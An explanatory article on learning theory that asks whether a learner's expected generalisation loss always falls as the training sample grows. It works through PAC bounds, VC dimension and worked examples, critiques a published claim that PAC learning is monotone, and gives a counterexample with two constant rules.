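# Does more data always lower the loss? Monotonicity of generalisation loss in PAC-learnable problems

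## What it means for loss to fall as the sample grows

Generalisation loss is the average error of a learned rule on examples it was not trained on. A learning curve plots this loss against the number of training examples. Theorems in statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of learning from random samples, give conditions under which the loss comes close to the best attainable value once the sample is large enough. It is a separate question whether the loss falls, or at least never rises, with each added example. This question is fairly new as a formal problem. In *Open Problem*, Viering, Mey and Loog (2019) asked whether a learning algorithm performs better, in expectation, when its training set gains one example.

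### Learning a cut-off on a line

Suppose a type of component works at low temperatures and fails at high ones. An engineer tests n components, each at a random temperature x, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and records x with a label y, which is 1 if the component worked and 0 if it failed. The n labelled points are the sample, or training set, written Sₙ. The theory assumes that the points come independently from one probability distribution D, which the engineer does not know.

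To predict the results of new tests, the engineer wants a rule of the form "works if x is below a, fails otherwise". Each value of a gives one rule, called a hypothesis, and the set of all these rules is the hypothesis class. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), a standard textbook, uses this class as its first example of an infinite class that a machine can learn.

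A loss function scores one hypothesis on one example. Here it is the 0–1 loss, which is 0 for a right prediction and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of a hypothesis, or generalisation loss, is its average loss on new examples from D. With the 0–1 loss, the risk is the probability of a wrong prediction. If temperatures are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the true cut-off is 0.5, a hypothesis with its cut-off at 0.6 is wrong for every temperature between 0.5 and 0.6, so its risk is 0.1.

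The engineer cannot compute the risk without knowing D, but can compute the empirical risk, which is the average loss on the sample. An empirical risk minimiser (ERM) is a learner that outputs a hypothesis with the lowest empirical risk in the class. Often several hypotheses share that lowest value. If the hottest component that worked was at 0.40 and the coolest that failed was at 0.62, then every cut-off above 0.40 and up to 0.62 fits the sample perfectly. An ERM needs a rule for breaking such ties. It could choose the midpoint of the gap, here 0.51, or the upper end, which is the lowest temperature at which a component failed, here 0.62. (If all the components worked, or all failed, the end of the scale replaces the missing point.) Both rules give ERMs for the same class, but the two learners have different learning curves.

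This problem is realizable, meaning that some hypothesis in the class has zero risk. If the test rig recorded the wrong result one time in ten, no cut-off could have a risk below 0.1. Agnostic learning covers such cases because it does not assume that a perfect hypothesis exists. The fair measure there is the excess risk, which is the risk of the learned hypothesis minus the lowest risk in the class.

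Because the sample is random, the hypothesis learned from it and that hypothesis's risk are random too. The expected risk is the average risk over all samples of size n. Under the upper-end rule, the risk exceeds t only if none of the n tests falls in the stretch of length t just above the true cut-off, which has probability (1 − t)ⁿ. Integrating this probability over t from 0 to 0.5 gives an expected risk of (1 − (½)ⁿ⁺¹)/(n + 1). The same method gives (1 − (½)ⁿ)/(2(n + 1)) for the midpoint rule.

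### PAC learnability and VC dimension

Leslie Valiant introduced probably approximately correct (PAC) learning in 1984. Its definition uses an accuracy parameter ε, the most risk the user will accept, and a parameter δ, the acceptable chance of exceeding that risk, so the confidence is 1 − δ. δ cannot be zero because there is always a small chance that every test happens to take place at nearly the same temperature. ε cannot be zero because even a representative sample is finite and leaves a gap around the cut-off.

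A hypothesis class is PAC learnable if there are a learner and a function m(ε, δ) with the following property. For every ε and δ between 0 and 1, and every distribution on which some hypothesis in the class has zero risk, the learner, given at least m(ε, δ) examples, returns a hypothesis of risk at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The agnostic version allows any distribution and instead requires an excess risk of at most ε.

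The definition fixes the sample size before the distribution, so the same size must work for every distribution. For cut-offs in the realizable case, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that ln(2/δ)/ε examples suffice for an ERM. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 37 tests are enough, wherever the true cut-off lies, however the temperatures are spread and however the learner breaks ties. The agnostic case needs more examples, because the number grows like 1/ε² instead of roughly 1/ε.

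Whether a class is learnable in this sense depends on its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Cut-offs have VC dimension 1. They can give a single temperature either label, since a cut-off above it labels it "works" and a cut-off below it labels it "fails". But they cannot label any two temperatures in all four possible ways, because a cut-off that labels the lower one "fails" also labels the higher one "fails".

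Intervals, which label every point between two ends as 1, have VC dimension 2 by a similar argument. The dimension often equals the number of adjustable parameters, but Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a class of sine waves with one parameter and infinite VC dimension. The dimension also does not always grow with the size of the class, since a thousand cut-offs on a grid still have dimension 1.

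For binary classification with the 0–1 loss, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Delle Rose, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2023), in *Find a witness or shatter*, trace the dimension to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in 1971 and its link with PAC learnability to Anselm Blumer and colleagues in 1989. An infinite VC dimension rules out learnability because, for every n, the class can label some set of 2n points in every way. The labels of n of those points then carry no information about the rest, so any learner with only n examples will fail on some distribution over the 2n points. The converse is harder to prove. If the dimension is finite, every ERM is a successful PAC learner, whatever its tie-breaking rule. The theorem therefore doesn't distinguish between the midpoint and upper-end rules, although one has a higher expected risk than the other at every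 sample size.

### Four things that might shrink

"The loss goes down with more data" can refer to the loss in a single run, the expected risk, the whole distribution of the risk, or the proven bound. Much of the disagreement over monotonicity comes from switching between these meanings.

In a single run, the engineer keeps adding to one sample and tracks the risk of the resulting hypothesis. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, call this an individual learning curve and warn that a single training set may deviate a good deal from the expected behaviour. With the midpoint rule, the risk can rise as early as the third test. After a success at 0.40 and a failure at 0.62, the rule's cut-off is 0.51 and its risk is 0.01. If a third component then works at 0.48, the midpoint moves to 0.55 and the risk rises to 0.05. The third result is correct and closer to the true cut-off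 than either of the first two, but those two happened to sit almost evenly around it, so replacing one of them moved the midpoint further away. Such increases are common. With uniform temperatures and a large sample, one in three of the new examples that move the midpoint raises the risk.

The expected risk averages over this luck. For the midpoint rule, two steps in three lower the loss and one raises it, but the decreases outweigh the increases, so the expected risk falls. Most authors mean the expected risk when they refer to "the" learning curve, and the 2019 open problem concerns it too. Nobody can observe it directly on real data, because D is unknown. Practitioners estimate it by training on many subsets of each size and testing on held-out examples, so a bump in a measured curve may come from the learner or from leftover noise.

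Expected risk can also fall while the chance of a very bad result rises. Suppose a learner's risk is always 0.2 at one sample size, while at the next it is 0.1 in 95 runs out of 100 and 1 in the other five. The expected risk drops from 0.2 to 0.145, but a user now has a one-in-twenty chance of getting a useless hypothesis, up from zero. A stricter condition covers the whole distribution of the risk by requiring that, for every level t, the chance of a risk above t never rises as the sample grows. The upper-end rule meets this condition under uniform temperatures, because that chance is (1 − t)ⁿ, which falls as n grows for every t between 0 and 1. The chance of a risk above 0.1, for example, is 35% after 10 tests, 12% after 20 and 2% after 37. A learner that meets the condition also has an expected risk that never rises, because the mean is the sum of these chances over all levels. The converse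 fails, as the first example shows. In *Monotonic Learning in the PAC Framework*, Li, Zhang and Li (2025) prefer to describe monotonicity through a distribution because it is more informative than the mean, although the distribution they use comes from a PAC bound.

Viering, Mey and Loog, in *Making Learners (More) Monotone*, use another variant, monotonicity with high probability. This variant again applies the requirement to individual runs, but allows the loss to rise occasionally.

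The last quantity is the proven upper bound on the risk, which comes from solving the sample-size formula for ε. For cut-offs, the risk after n tests is, with 95% probability, at most ln(40)/n, or about 3.69/n. This bound shrinks with every added test because n is in the denominator. For uniform temperatures and a true cut-off of 0.5, the bound compares with the exact expected risks as follows.

| Tests | Expected risk, midpoint rule | Expected risk, upper-end rule | PAC bound at 95% confidence |
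|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 3.69 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.292 | 1.84 |
| 3 | 0.109 | 0.234 | 1.23 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.091 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.0050 | 0.0099 | 0.037 |

The bound is vacuous for the first three sample sizes, because no error rate can exceed 1. For larger samples it is true but loose, partly because it has to cover every distribution at once and partly because it is an upper limit that holds with 95% probability, rather than an average.

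Hanneke, Shafer and Tolstikhin (2022) describe a deeper gap between worst-case rates and actual curves. The worst-case rate for a class of VC dimension d is about d/n, yet the curve for each distribution may fall exponentially fast. Suppose the rig has only ten temperature settings, all equally likely. The upper-end rule has zero risk once it has received the lowest failing setting, and the chance that this has not happened after n tests is 0.9ⁿ. To keep the risk near 1/n, an adversary must pick a new distribution for each n, with a probability of about 1/n placed right next to the cut-off. The worst-case rate follows the highest risk across all these curves at each n, so it need not have the same shape as any of them.

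The monotonicity of the required sample size m(ε, δ) can also be confused with that of the loss. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David ask readers to prove, as an exercise, that m(ε, δ) never increases as ε or δ increases. This result holds for every PAC learnable class, but it describes how many examples a guarantee requires and does not involve the learning curve.

### Local, weak and global monotonicity

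Loog, Viering and Mey (2019), in *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity*, turned the question about expected risk into a set of definitions that most later work has adopted. Write A(Sₙ) for the hypothesis that learner A outputs on sample Sₙ, and R for the risk under D. The learner is locally monotonic, for a given distribution D, loss function and sample size n, if

E[ R(A(Sₙ₊₁)) − R(A(Sₙ)) ] ≤ 0,

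where E is the average over samples drawn from D. In words: take the risk after one more example, subtract the risk before it, and average over everything the sample might have been; the result must not be positive. A tie passes. The midpoint rule in the table is locally monotonic at n = 1 even though the second test brings no improvement at all, and its formula shows that it stays so at every larger n for that one distribution.

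A guarantee for one known distribution is of little use to an engineer who does not know D. Loog and colleagues therefore extend the requirement to all distributions on a domain (the set of possible examples), with n still fixed. A learner is weakly monotonic if this stronger requirement holds at every n from some size N onward. It is globally monotonic if N can be 1, so that the expected loss never rises for any distribution or sample size.

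Weak monotonicity allows for learners whose error is known to peak at small samples, as the number of examples approaches the number of input dimensions. These learners fail the global version, but their expected loss might still stop rising once the sample reaches some size N. This N may depend on the domain but not on the distribution, just as the sample size in the PAC definition must work for every distribution. To refute weak monotonicity, it is therefore enough to find, beyond every N, some n and some distribution for which the expected loss rises. Because the distribution may change with n, a learner can fail the definition even if there is no single problem on which its loss keeps rising.

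The definitions also depend on the loss function. Loog and colleagues judge each ERM by the same loss it minimises on the sample, reasoning that a learner designed for one loss has no obvious reason to improve steadily on another.

If the domain contains only realizable cut-off problems, we can prove that the upper-end rule has the global property. The rule sets its cut-off at the lowest failing temperature so far. A new test can lower that value or leave it unchanged, but can never take it below the true cut-off, so the region of wrong predictions never grows. The risk therefore cannot rise in any single run, which means it cannot rise on average, whatever the distribution of temperatures. This argument depends entirely on the tie-breaking rule and does not carry over to the midpoint.

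### The common expectation

Textbooks mostly take falling learning curves for granted. The University of Toronto's *Lecture 5* (2020), notes for a machine-learning course, says that more training data "should only help generalization", because a larger training set is more likely to contain a close match for any test example, and because accidental regularities, patterns that hold in the sample by chance, become rarer. A margin note adds that a test error which grows with the number of examples is a sign of a bug in the code or something wrong with the model. This argument is plausible for averages, though not a proof, and it is too strong for single runs, as the third temperature test showed.

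Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David are more careful when they discuss, on page 153, what to do when a learner performs badly. They suggest plotting its error on held-out data for growing portions of the training set. If the class contains a perfect hypothesis and the sample is large enough, they write, that error "must start decreasing once the training set size is larger than the VC-dimension". If the sample is smaller than the VC dimension and the class fits the problem badly, they expect an error near one half throughout. They say when the error starts to fall, but not whether it then falls without interruption. A few lines later they write only that the validation error "tends to decrease". The midpoint rule happens to fit their remark exactly. The VC dimension is 1, and the rule's expected risk is flat from one test to two and falls from then on.

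Practitioners seem to hold the stronger belief. Loog and colleagues report that the large majority of the researchers and practitioners they talked to took it for granted that more data improves performance, and blamed any exception on the experimental set-up, limited data or too few repetitions. Sellke and Yin (2025), in *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, still call it natural to expect monotone curves, though they cite simple counterexamples.

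Researchers disagree about whether PAC learnability guarantees that more data never raises the expected risk. Li and colleagues hold that it does, and that a deterministic empirical risk minimiser (ERM) is monotone whenever its hypothesis class is finite or has finite VC dimension. Loog and colleagues hold that PAC guarantees are only upper bounds, so the expected risk can rise even while the bound falls. Bousquet, Daniely and colleagues (2022) prove that every learnable class has some monotone PAC learner, though it need not be the original ERM.

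## The view that PAC learnability makes learning monotone

PAC analyses normally fix a target accuracy ε and confidence 1 − δ, then derive how many examples a learner needs to reach them. Li and colleagues instead fix the sample size n and ask how likely a learner is to reach each level of accuracy. Together, these probabilities define a distribution over the error, and the whole distribution moves towards zero as n grows. From this they conclude that learning itself is monotone.

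The distribution comes from a bound on the learner's chance of failure. The bound has a different form for finite classes that contain a perfect hypothesis, finite classes that may not contain one, and infinite classes.

### Finite classes with a perfect hypothesis

Suppose the engineer now takes ten yes-or-no measurements of each component, and a component works only if certain measurements have particular results, such as no on the first, yes on the third and yes on the fifth. Logicians call such a rule a conjunction. For each measurement, a rule can require a yes, require a no, or leave it out, so the class contains 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules. Li and colleagues use this class as an example.

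In a realizable problem, an ERM outputs a rule that fits every example in the sample. The learner fails at accuracy ε if that rule is bad, meaning its risk is above ε. To bound the chance of failure, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David begin with a single bad rule. It labels a random example correctly with probability less than 1 − ε. The examples are independent, so it labels all n correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−nε). For example, a rule that is wrong more than a tenth of the time has at most about a 7% chance of fitting 25 examples, and less than one chance in 30,000 of fitting 100.

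That calculation applies to a rule named in advance. The learner chooses its rule after seeing the sample, from among those that fit, and with thousands of bad rules in the class one of them may fit by luck. The union bound deals with this problem. It is the fact that the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their separate chances. The class has at most |H| bad rules, where |H| is the number of hypotheses in it, so

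P[ risk > ε ] ≤ |H| exp(−nε).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives a sufficient sample size of ln(|H|/δ)/ε. For the 59,049 conjunctions, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 140 examples. This number depends on the class size only through its logarithm, so doubling the number of rules adds about seven examples.

The formula rests on a fact that supports the monotone view more directly. Once an example rules out a hypothesis, no later example can bring it back, so the set of hypotheses that fit the sample perfectly can shrink but never grow. The highest risk in that set therefore cannot rise, even in a single run. In the temperature problem, the third test raised the midpoint rule's risk, but the highest-risk cut-off that fitted the sample stayed at 0.62, with a risk of 0.12. An ERM that always happened to pick the highest-risk hypothesis in the set would be monotone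 in every realizable problem.

### Finite classes without a perfect hypothesis

If the test rig sometimes records a wrong result, the best rule in the class may misfit part of the sample, and a worse rule may fit it better. Counting the rules that fit the whole sample then no longer helps. The proof instead has to bound how far each rule's empirical risk can be from its true risk.

Hoeffding's inequality does this for one hypothesis at a time. It guarantees that an average of n independent values between 0 and 1 lies more than t from its expected value with probability at most 2 exp(−2nt²). The empirical risk of a fixed hypothesis on n examples is such an average. The chance that it is off by more than 0.1 is at most 27% with 100 examples and at most about four in a billion with 1,000. The union bound again extends the result to the whole class, so the chance that any hypothesis is off by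 more than t is at most 2|H| exp(−2nt²).

It remains to turn this into a statement about the hypothesis that the learner outputs. Suppose that every empirical risk in the class is within ε/2 of the true risk. The true risk of the output is then at most ε/2 above its empirical risk. Its empirical risk is no higher than that of the best hypothesis, because the learner chose the minimum. And the best hypothesis has an empirical risk at most ε/2 above its own true risk. Adding these up, the excess risk of the output is at most ε. The full ε arises only if luck flatters the chosen hypothesis by ε/2 and slights the best one by the same amount. Putting t = ε/2 into the previous bound gives

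P[ excess risk > ε ] ≤ 2|H| exp(−nε²/2).

This bound requires far more examples because of the square. For the conjunctions, at the same accuracy and confidence, the number rises from 140 to about 2,935.

### Infinite classes and the growth function

Both bounds contain |H|, so they give no guarantee for the infinite class of temperature cut-offs. But most of those cut-offs are indistinguishable on any given sample. Ten different temperatures divide the line into 11 intervals, and all cut-offs within one interval label the ten points alike. The class can therefore produce only 11 of the 1,024 possible labellings.

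The growth function τ(n) is the largest number of different labellings that a class can produce on n points. For cut-offs it is n + 1. For intervals it is 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2, which is 56 for ten points. For a class of VC dimension d, it doubles with every point up to n = d. Beyond that, it is at most (en/d)ᵈ, where e ≈ 2.718, so it grows no faster than a polynomial of degree d. This bound is usually called Sauer's lemma, though Sauer, Shelah and Perles found it independently.

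The union bound requires a list of hypotheses fixed before the sample is drawn. It therefore does not justify simply replacing |H| with (en/d)ᵈ in the realizable bound, as Li and colleagues did in their January 2025 preprint. Two cut-offs that agree on the sample may differ elsewhere, and the groups of cut-offs that agree change with each sample.

The standard proof avoids the difficulty by imagining a second sample of n examples. Suppose some hypothesis has an average loss on the first sample that differs from its expected loss by more than ε. Its average loss on the second sample will probably be close to its expected loss, so the two averages will differ by more than ε/2. When n is at least 2/ε², this happens at least half of the time. The chance that the first sample is misleading is therefore at most twice the chance that the two averages differ by more than ε/2 for some hypothesis.

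All the relevant points now lie in one pool of 2n, on which the class can produce at most τ(2n) labellings. Suppose we fix the pool, pair up its points and toss a coin for each pair to decide which point goes into which sample. Then, by Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a given labelling's empirical risks on the two samples differ by more than ε/2 is at most 2 exp(−nε²/8). Summing over the labellings and doubling gives a bound of 4τ(2n) exp(−nε²/8) on the probability that any empirical risk in the class differs from the true risk by more than ε.

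An ERM needs the empirical risks to be accurate to ε/2, as in the finite case, so ε/2 replaces ε and the 8 becomes 32. With Sauer's lemma for 2n points, the result is

P[ excess risk > ε ] ≤ 4(2en/d)ᵈ exp(−nε²/32).

Li and colleagues use this bound in the revised version of their paper. The inequality before it in their appendix mistakenly uses the lowest possible risk instead of the empirical risk, but the final bound is correct.

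The bound is very loose at ordinary sample sizes. For temperature cut-offs at 95% confidence, it first drops below 1 at 385 tests, while the realizable bound for cut-offs needs only 4. But the looser bound allows for faulty test results and covers every class of VC dimension 1.

### The bound distribution

In each of the three bounds, the chance that the excess risk is above an error level ε at sample size n is at most some number B(n, ε). Li and colleagues treat this inequality as an equality. If the chance of exceeding ε were exactly B(n, ε), the chance of staying at or below ε would be 1 − B(n, ε), and these values for all ε would define a distribution.

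Two corrections make it a proper one. For small ε, B(n, ε) is greater than 1, which no probability can be, so Li and colleagues set the chance of reaching such an accuracy to 0. And since no error rate exceeds 1, they set the chance of a risk of at most 1 to 1. The result is the bound distribution

Fₙ(ε) = 1 − min(1, B(n, ε)) for ε below 1, and Fₙ(ε) = 1 for ε of 1 or more.

In the agnostic case, the upper end can be a little lower, because the excess risk cannot exceed 1 minus the lowest risk in the class.

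For a finite class in the realizable case, Fₙ is 0 until ε = ln|H|/n, then rises along the curve 1 − |H| exp(−nε) and jumps to 1 at ε = 1. The jump represents the cases in which the bound excludes nothing. In one of Li and colleagues' illustrations, the class has a billion hypotheses. With 22 examples, the distribution begins at an error of 0.94, and about 28% of the probability is in the jump. With 35 examples, it begins at 0.59, and the probability in the jump is less than one in a million.

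Li and colleagues also describe the distribution by its density, which is the slope of Fₙ. In the agnostic case, the density they print for finite classes is not the derivative of the distribution they define. The correct one, between the start of the distribution and the jump, is

fₙ(ε) = 2|H| nε exp(−nε²/2).

The density in their appendix for classes of finite VC dimension has a similar error. It is constant in ε, whereas the derivative of the distribution function is 4(2en/d)ᵈ (nε/16) exp(−nε²/32). Neither error invalidates the proof of monotonicity, which needs only Fₙ.

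### Why the distribution moves towards zero

For a finite class H and any error level ε, one more example multiplies the realizable bound |H| exp(−nε) by exp(−ε) and the agnostic bound 2|H| exp(−nε²/2) by exp(−ε²/2). Both factors are below 1, so the chance of exceeding ε under the bound distribution falls with every example, or stays at 1 while the cap applies.

This holds for every ε, so the bound distribution meets the strict condition that no level of risk becomes more likely to be exceeded. Its mean and percentiles therefore never rise. For any ε above zero, the bound also shrinks towards 0 as n grows, so the distribution concentrates near zero excess risk. The bound shrinks slowly when ε is small. At ε = 0.1, one more example cuts it by 9.5% in the realizable case and by only 0.5% in the agnostic case.

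The VC bound needs more care because n appears in it twice. The factor (2en/d)ᵈ grows with the sample size, while exp(−nε²/32) shrinks. Setting the derivative of their product with respect to n to zero shows that the product rises until n = 32d/ε² and then falls. Read literally, the bound gets worse with more data until n reaches that value.

Capping the expression at 1 removes the problem. At n = d the expression is already above 4, because (2e)ᵈ is at least 5.4 and the exponential factor is not small enough to offset it for any d. The expression rises to a peak of 4(64/ε²)ᵈ at n = 32d/ε² and then falls. The capped value therefore stays at 1 from n = d until the expression drops below 1, and falls after that. For temperature cut-offs and ε = 0.5, the uncapped expression peaks at 1,024 at 128 tests and first drops below 1 at 1,314, so the capped version is flat up to 1,313 tests and falls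 thereafter.

The bound is restricted to n ≥ d because the polynomial limit on the growth function does not hold for much smaller samples. With d = 100 and a single example, the expression is practically zero, which would wrongly imply that one example guarantees near-perfect learning. The bound therefore has to count as vacuous for n < d. With that condition, the bound distribution is monotone for every class of finite VC dimension.

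### A class of 59,049 conjunctions

For the conjunctions, the natural logarithm of 59,049 is 10.99, so in the realizable case the bound does not constrain the error until the eleventh example. After 25 examples the distribution starts at an error of 10.99/25, or 0.439. It assigns zero probability to any lower error, although an actual learner may well achieve one.

The mean of the distribution is the area above the curve Fₙ between 0 and 1. Up to the starting point, that area is a rectangle of height 1 and width ln|H|/n. Beyond it, the height decays exponentially, which adds an area of almost exactly 1/n when the jump at 1 is negligible. The mean is therefore about (1 + ln|H|)/n, which is 0.48 at 25 examples and 0.24 at 50.

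| Examples | Start, realizable | Mean, realizable | Start, agnostic | Mean, agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 0.439 | 0.479 | 0.967 | 0.989 |
| 50 | 0.220 | 0.240 | 0.683 | 0.712 |
| 100 | 0.110 | 0.120 | 0.483 | 0.503 |
| 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.153 | 0.159 |

Doubling the sample halves the realizable figures once the bound is informative. Halving the agnostic figures takes four times as many examples.

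The real risk is no more likely to exceed any given level than a draw from the bound distribution, so the mean of that distribution also bounds the expected risk, which is at most about 12/n for any ERM for this class in any realizable problem. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David set the general version as an exercise. For a loss between 0 and 1, the PAC condition, that the chance of a risk above any ε eventually drops below any δ, is equivalent to the expected risk tending to zero.

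This supports a weaker, undisputed form of monotonicity, in which enough additional data always lowers the expected risk. Suppose the expected risk of some ERM for the conjunctions is 0.1 after 25 examples. The limit is below 0.1 from 120 examples onward, so from then on the expected risk stays lower than it was at 25. The same reasoning works from any starting point with an expected risk above zero, and in the agnostic case it works for the excess risk. The limit also restricts how much a single example can raise the expected risk, since no increase after 1,000 examples can be larger than 0.012. A user who can choose between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, and who cares only about the order of magnitude of the loss, may need no stronger guarantee.

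### The best achievable worst case

Another argument for the view uses the minimax expected risk instead of a bound. Suppose a designer chooses a learning method for samples of size n, and an adversary who knows the method then chooses the distribution on which its expected risk is highest. The minimax expected risk is the lowest the designer can make this worst-case risk.

The lowest worst-case loss that any method can attain from n examples cannot rise with n. A method for n + 1 examples can ignore the last one and do what the best method for n examples does, which gives it the same worst-case loss, so the best method for n + 1 examples must be at least as good. (If no single method attains the lowest value, one that comes arbitrarily close will do.) *Lecture-17*, lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science, records the result for statistical estimation in general, for any number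 of independent observations.

The expected risk has an exact formula in a small version of the temperature problem. Suppose the engineer knows that the true cut-off is either 0.4 or 0.6, and let p be the probability that a test falls between the two. One test in that range reveals the cut-off and brings the risk to zero. The chance that none of n tests falls there is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the engineer can then do no better than choose by tossing a coin. The choice is wrong half of the time, and a wrong choice has a risk of p. The expected risk is therefore p(1 − p)ⁿ/2.

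The adversary chooses p. A larger p increases the loss from a mistake, but it also tends to reveal the true hypothesis in fewer tests. The worst case is p = 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of tests. The minimax expected risk falls with every test, from 0.125 after one to 0.074 after two, 0.053 after three and 0.018 after ten. The mean of the bound distribution for this class of two hypotheses is about 0.17 after ten tests, nearly ten times the minimax risk.

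In some problems the minimax curve is also the learning curve of a familiar method. *Lecture-17* derives the minimax risk for estimating an unknown point in d dimensions from n observations, with Gaussian noise of variance σ² in each direction and squared distance as the loss. This risk is dσ²/n. The average of the observations has exactly this expected loss wherever the point lies, so its learning curve falls with every observation.

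The minimax result does not require PAC learnability. If the VC dimension is infinite, the minimax expected risk is ½ at every sample size, since coin tossing achieves ½ and no learner has a lower worst-case expected risk. The curve is flat, so it never rises. A finite VC dimension makes the curve fall to zero, or to zero excess risk in the agnostic case.

PAC bounds follow this worst case quite closely in general shape. In the agnostic case, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give lower and upper limits on the number of examples that any learner needs, both proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² and differing only by a constant factor. The decline in the best agnostic bounds is therefore a real feature of the hardest problems, though the bound with 32 in the exponent is looser by a logarithmic factor as well as a constant. However, the designer in the minimax argument can choose a new method at each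 sample size and discard an example, whereas an ERM must fit whatever sample it receives.

### From the bound to the loss

Li and colleagues call the central section of their preprint "PAC learning is monotone". In the abstract of the January version, they make this claim for any ERM. In the abstract of the version published in *Knowledge-Based Systems* in November 2025, they limit it to deterministic ERMs, which always return the same hypothesis for the same sample. The published abstract also describes the bound distribution as an approximation to the learner's actual performance, and cites experiments on three classical learning problems in support.

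Li and colleagues formally define a learner as locally monotonic if the risk of the hypothesis from the larger sample is no higher than the risk of the hypothesis from the smaller one. This definition omits the average over samples that Loog and colleagues include, so read literally it would require that the risk never rise in any run. The midpoint rule already fails that requirement at the third temperature test. But Li and colleagues also write that models "should statistically have smaller generalization loss" when the samples are larger, which suggests a claim about the distribution of the risk. On this more charitable reading, they conclude that, for an ERM over any PAC learnable class, high levels of risk become less likely with each added example, and the expected risk falls as a result.

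Textbook language encourages the same inference. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David write that they have shown that, for finite classes, the excess risk of an ERM "decreases with m", where m is the sample size. Their proofs establish only that the upper bound on the excess risk decreases.

In the preprint, Li and colleagues move from the bound to the loss by redefining a symbol. They first define Fₙ(ε) as the actual probability that an ERM trained on n examples has a risk of at most ε. They then "take the worst case scenario" and use the same symbol for the formula that comes from the bound. Everything they prove afterwards concerns the formula. PAC theory guarantees only that the actual probability is at least the value of this formula. To conclude that the learner is monotone, one must also assume that the actual probability does not fall when the formula's value rises. The May 2025 revision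 of the preprint describes this link as conjectured, and Loog and colleagues had already rejected it in 2019.

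## The view that a shrinking bound leaves the loss free to rise

A PAC bound limits the loss at each sample size separately. Monotonicity requires that the loss not rise from one sample size to the next, which separate limits do not guarantee. For the 59,049 conjunctions in a realizable problem, the expected risk of any ERM is at most about 0.120 after 100 examples and 0.119 after 101. A learner whose expected risk rose from 0.02 to 0.05 between those sample sizes would satisfy both limits. The tighter limit forces the loss down only if the loss was already above 0.119, which would mean the bound was almost exact.

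Viering, Mey and Loog raised this objection when they posed their open problem in 2019. They wrote that the expected risk can rise as long as it stays below the bound, in a text reprinted in Viering's doctoral thesis, *On Safety in Machine Learning* (2023). PAC bounds hold with a stated probability, whereas monotonicity concerns an average. Loog and colleagues argue that bounds on the expected risk itself would still let it rise, because they are also only upper limits. The two limits for the conjunctions are upper limits on the expected risk.

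The same caution applies when comparing learners by their bounds. Sutherland (2024), in *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch*, lecture notes from the University of British Columbia, warns that upper bounds alone don't show how tight they are or whether one algorithm is better than another. Viering found a case in active learning, where the learner chooses which examples people should label. Methods with strictly better guarantees performed worse in experiments because the guarantees covered an unrealistic worst case.

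Viering and Loog point out that the worst-case distribution can change with n. So even a bound that is exact for the worst case at every n may not match the learning curve of any single problem.

None of this proves that the loss of an ERM ever rises in a PAC-learnable class. A few very small classes settle whether it does, and their expected risks are simple enough to calculate by hand.

### Two constant rules

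Suppose the components in a batch fail for reasons unrelated to temperature, and each works with probability 0.6. The engineer considers only two rules, "always works" and "always fails". The first is wrong 40% of the time and the second 60%, so the second has an excess risk of 0.2.

An ERM for this class chooses whichever prediction matches the majority of test results. In this example, it chooses "always fails" when there is a tie. Its expected risk is 0.4 plus 0.2 times the probability that it chooses "always fails". After one test that probability is 0.4, so the expected risk is 0.48. After two tests the learner chooses "always works" only if both components worked, which has probability 0.36. It chooses "always fails" the other 64% of the time, so the expected risk rises to 0.528.

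| Tests | Expected risk, ties to "always fails" | Expected risk, random ties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.480 | 0.480 |
| 2 | 0.528 | 0.480 |
| 3 | 0.470 | 0.470 |
| 4 | 0.505 | 0.470 |
| 5 | 0.463 | 0.463 |
| 6 | 0.491 | 0.463 |
| 7 | 0.458 | 0.458 |
| 8 | 0.481 | 0.458 |
| 9 | 0.453 | 0.453 |
| 10 | 0.473 | 0.453 |

The pattern continues forever. When the number of tests becomes even, the new result can change the choice only by creating a tie. If successes were ahead by one and the new component fails, the learner switches to the worse rule. If failures were ahead by one and the new component works, the learner stays where it is. Every switch at an even sample size is therefore a switch for the worse. Write T for the probability of a tie after 2k tests:

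T = C(2k, k) × 0.24ᵏ,

where C(2k, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 2k tests. Half of this probability comes from samples in which successes were ahead, so the expected risk rises by 0.2 × T/2 = 0.1T. The next test breaks the tie in favour of "always works" 60% of the time, so the expected risk then falls by 0.12T. Since T is never zero, the learner is not even weakly monotonic, and a single fixed distribution is enough to show it.

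The example meets every condition in Li and colleagues' abstract. The learner is a deterministic ERM, and its class is finite, with two members and a VC dimension of 1. Their claim is therefore false if it concerns the expected risk. It is also false on the more charitable reading that high levels of risk become less likely with each example, because the probability of the higher risk rises from 0.4 to 0.64 at the second test.

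The problem remains even when the bound is informative. For two hypotheses, the finite-class bound guarantees that the engineer ends up with the better rule with probability at least 44.8% after 99 tests and 45.9% after 100, but the actual probability falls from 97.8% to 97.3%. Inferring a falling loss from a shrinking bound requires ruling out such cases.

The example also shows why the minimax argument does not apply to an ERM. More data never raises the lowest worst-case loss that any method can attain, but it can raise the worst-case loss of a particular method. Across all possible probabilities that a component works, this learner's highest expected excess risk rises from 0.125 after one test to 0.220 after two.

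### When ties are random

Tossing a coin at each tie removes the rises in this example, as the last column of the table shows. Half of the samples that reach a tie come from a lead of one success and half from a lead of one failure, and with a coin toss the two kinds of switch cancel. The even-numbered tests then leave the loss unchanged on average.

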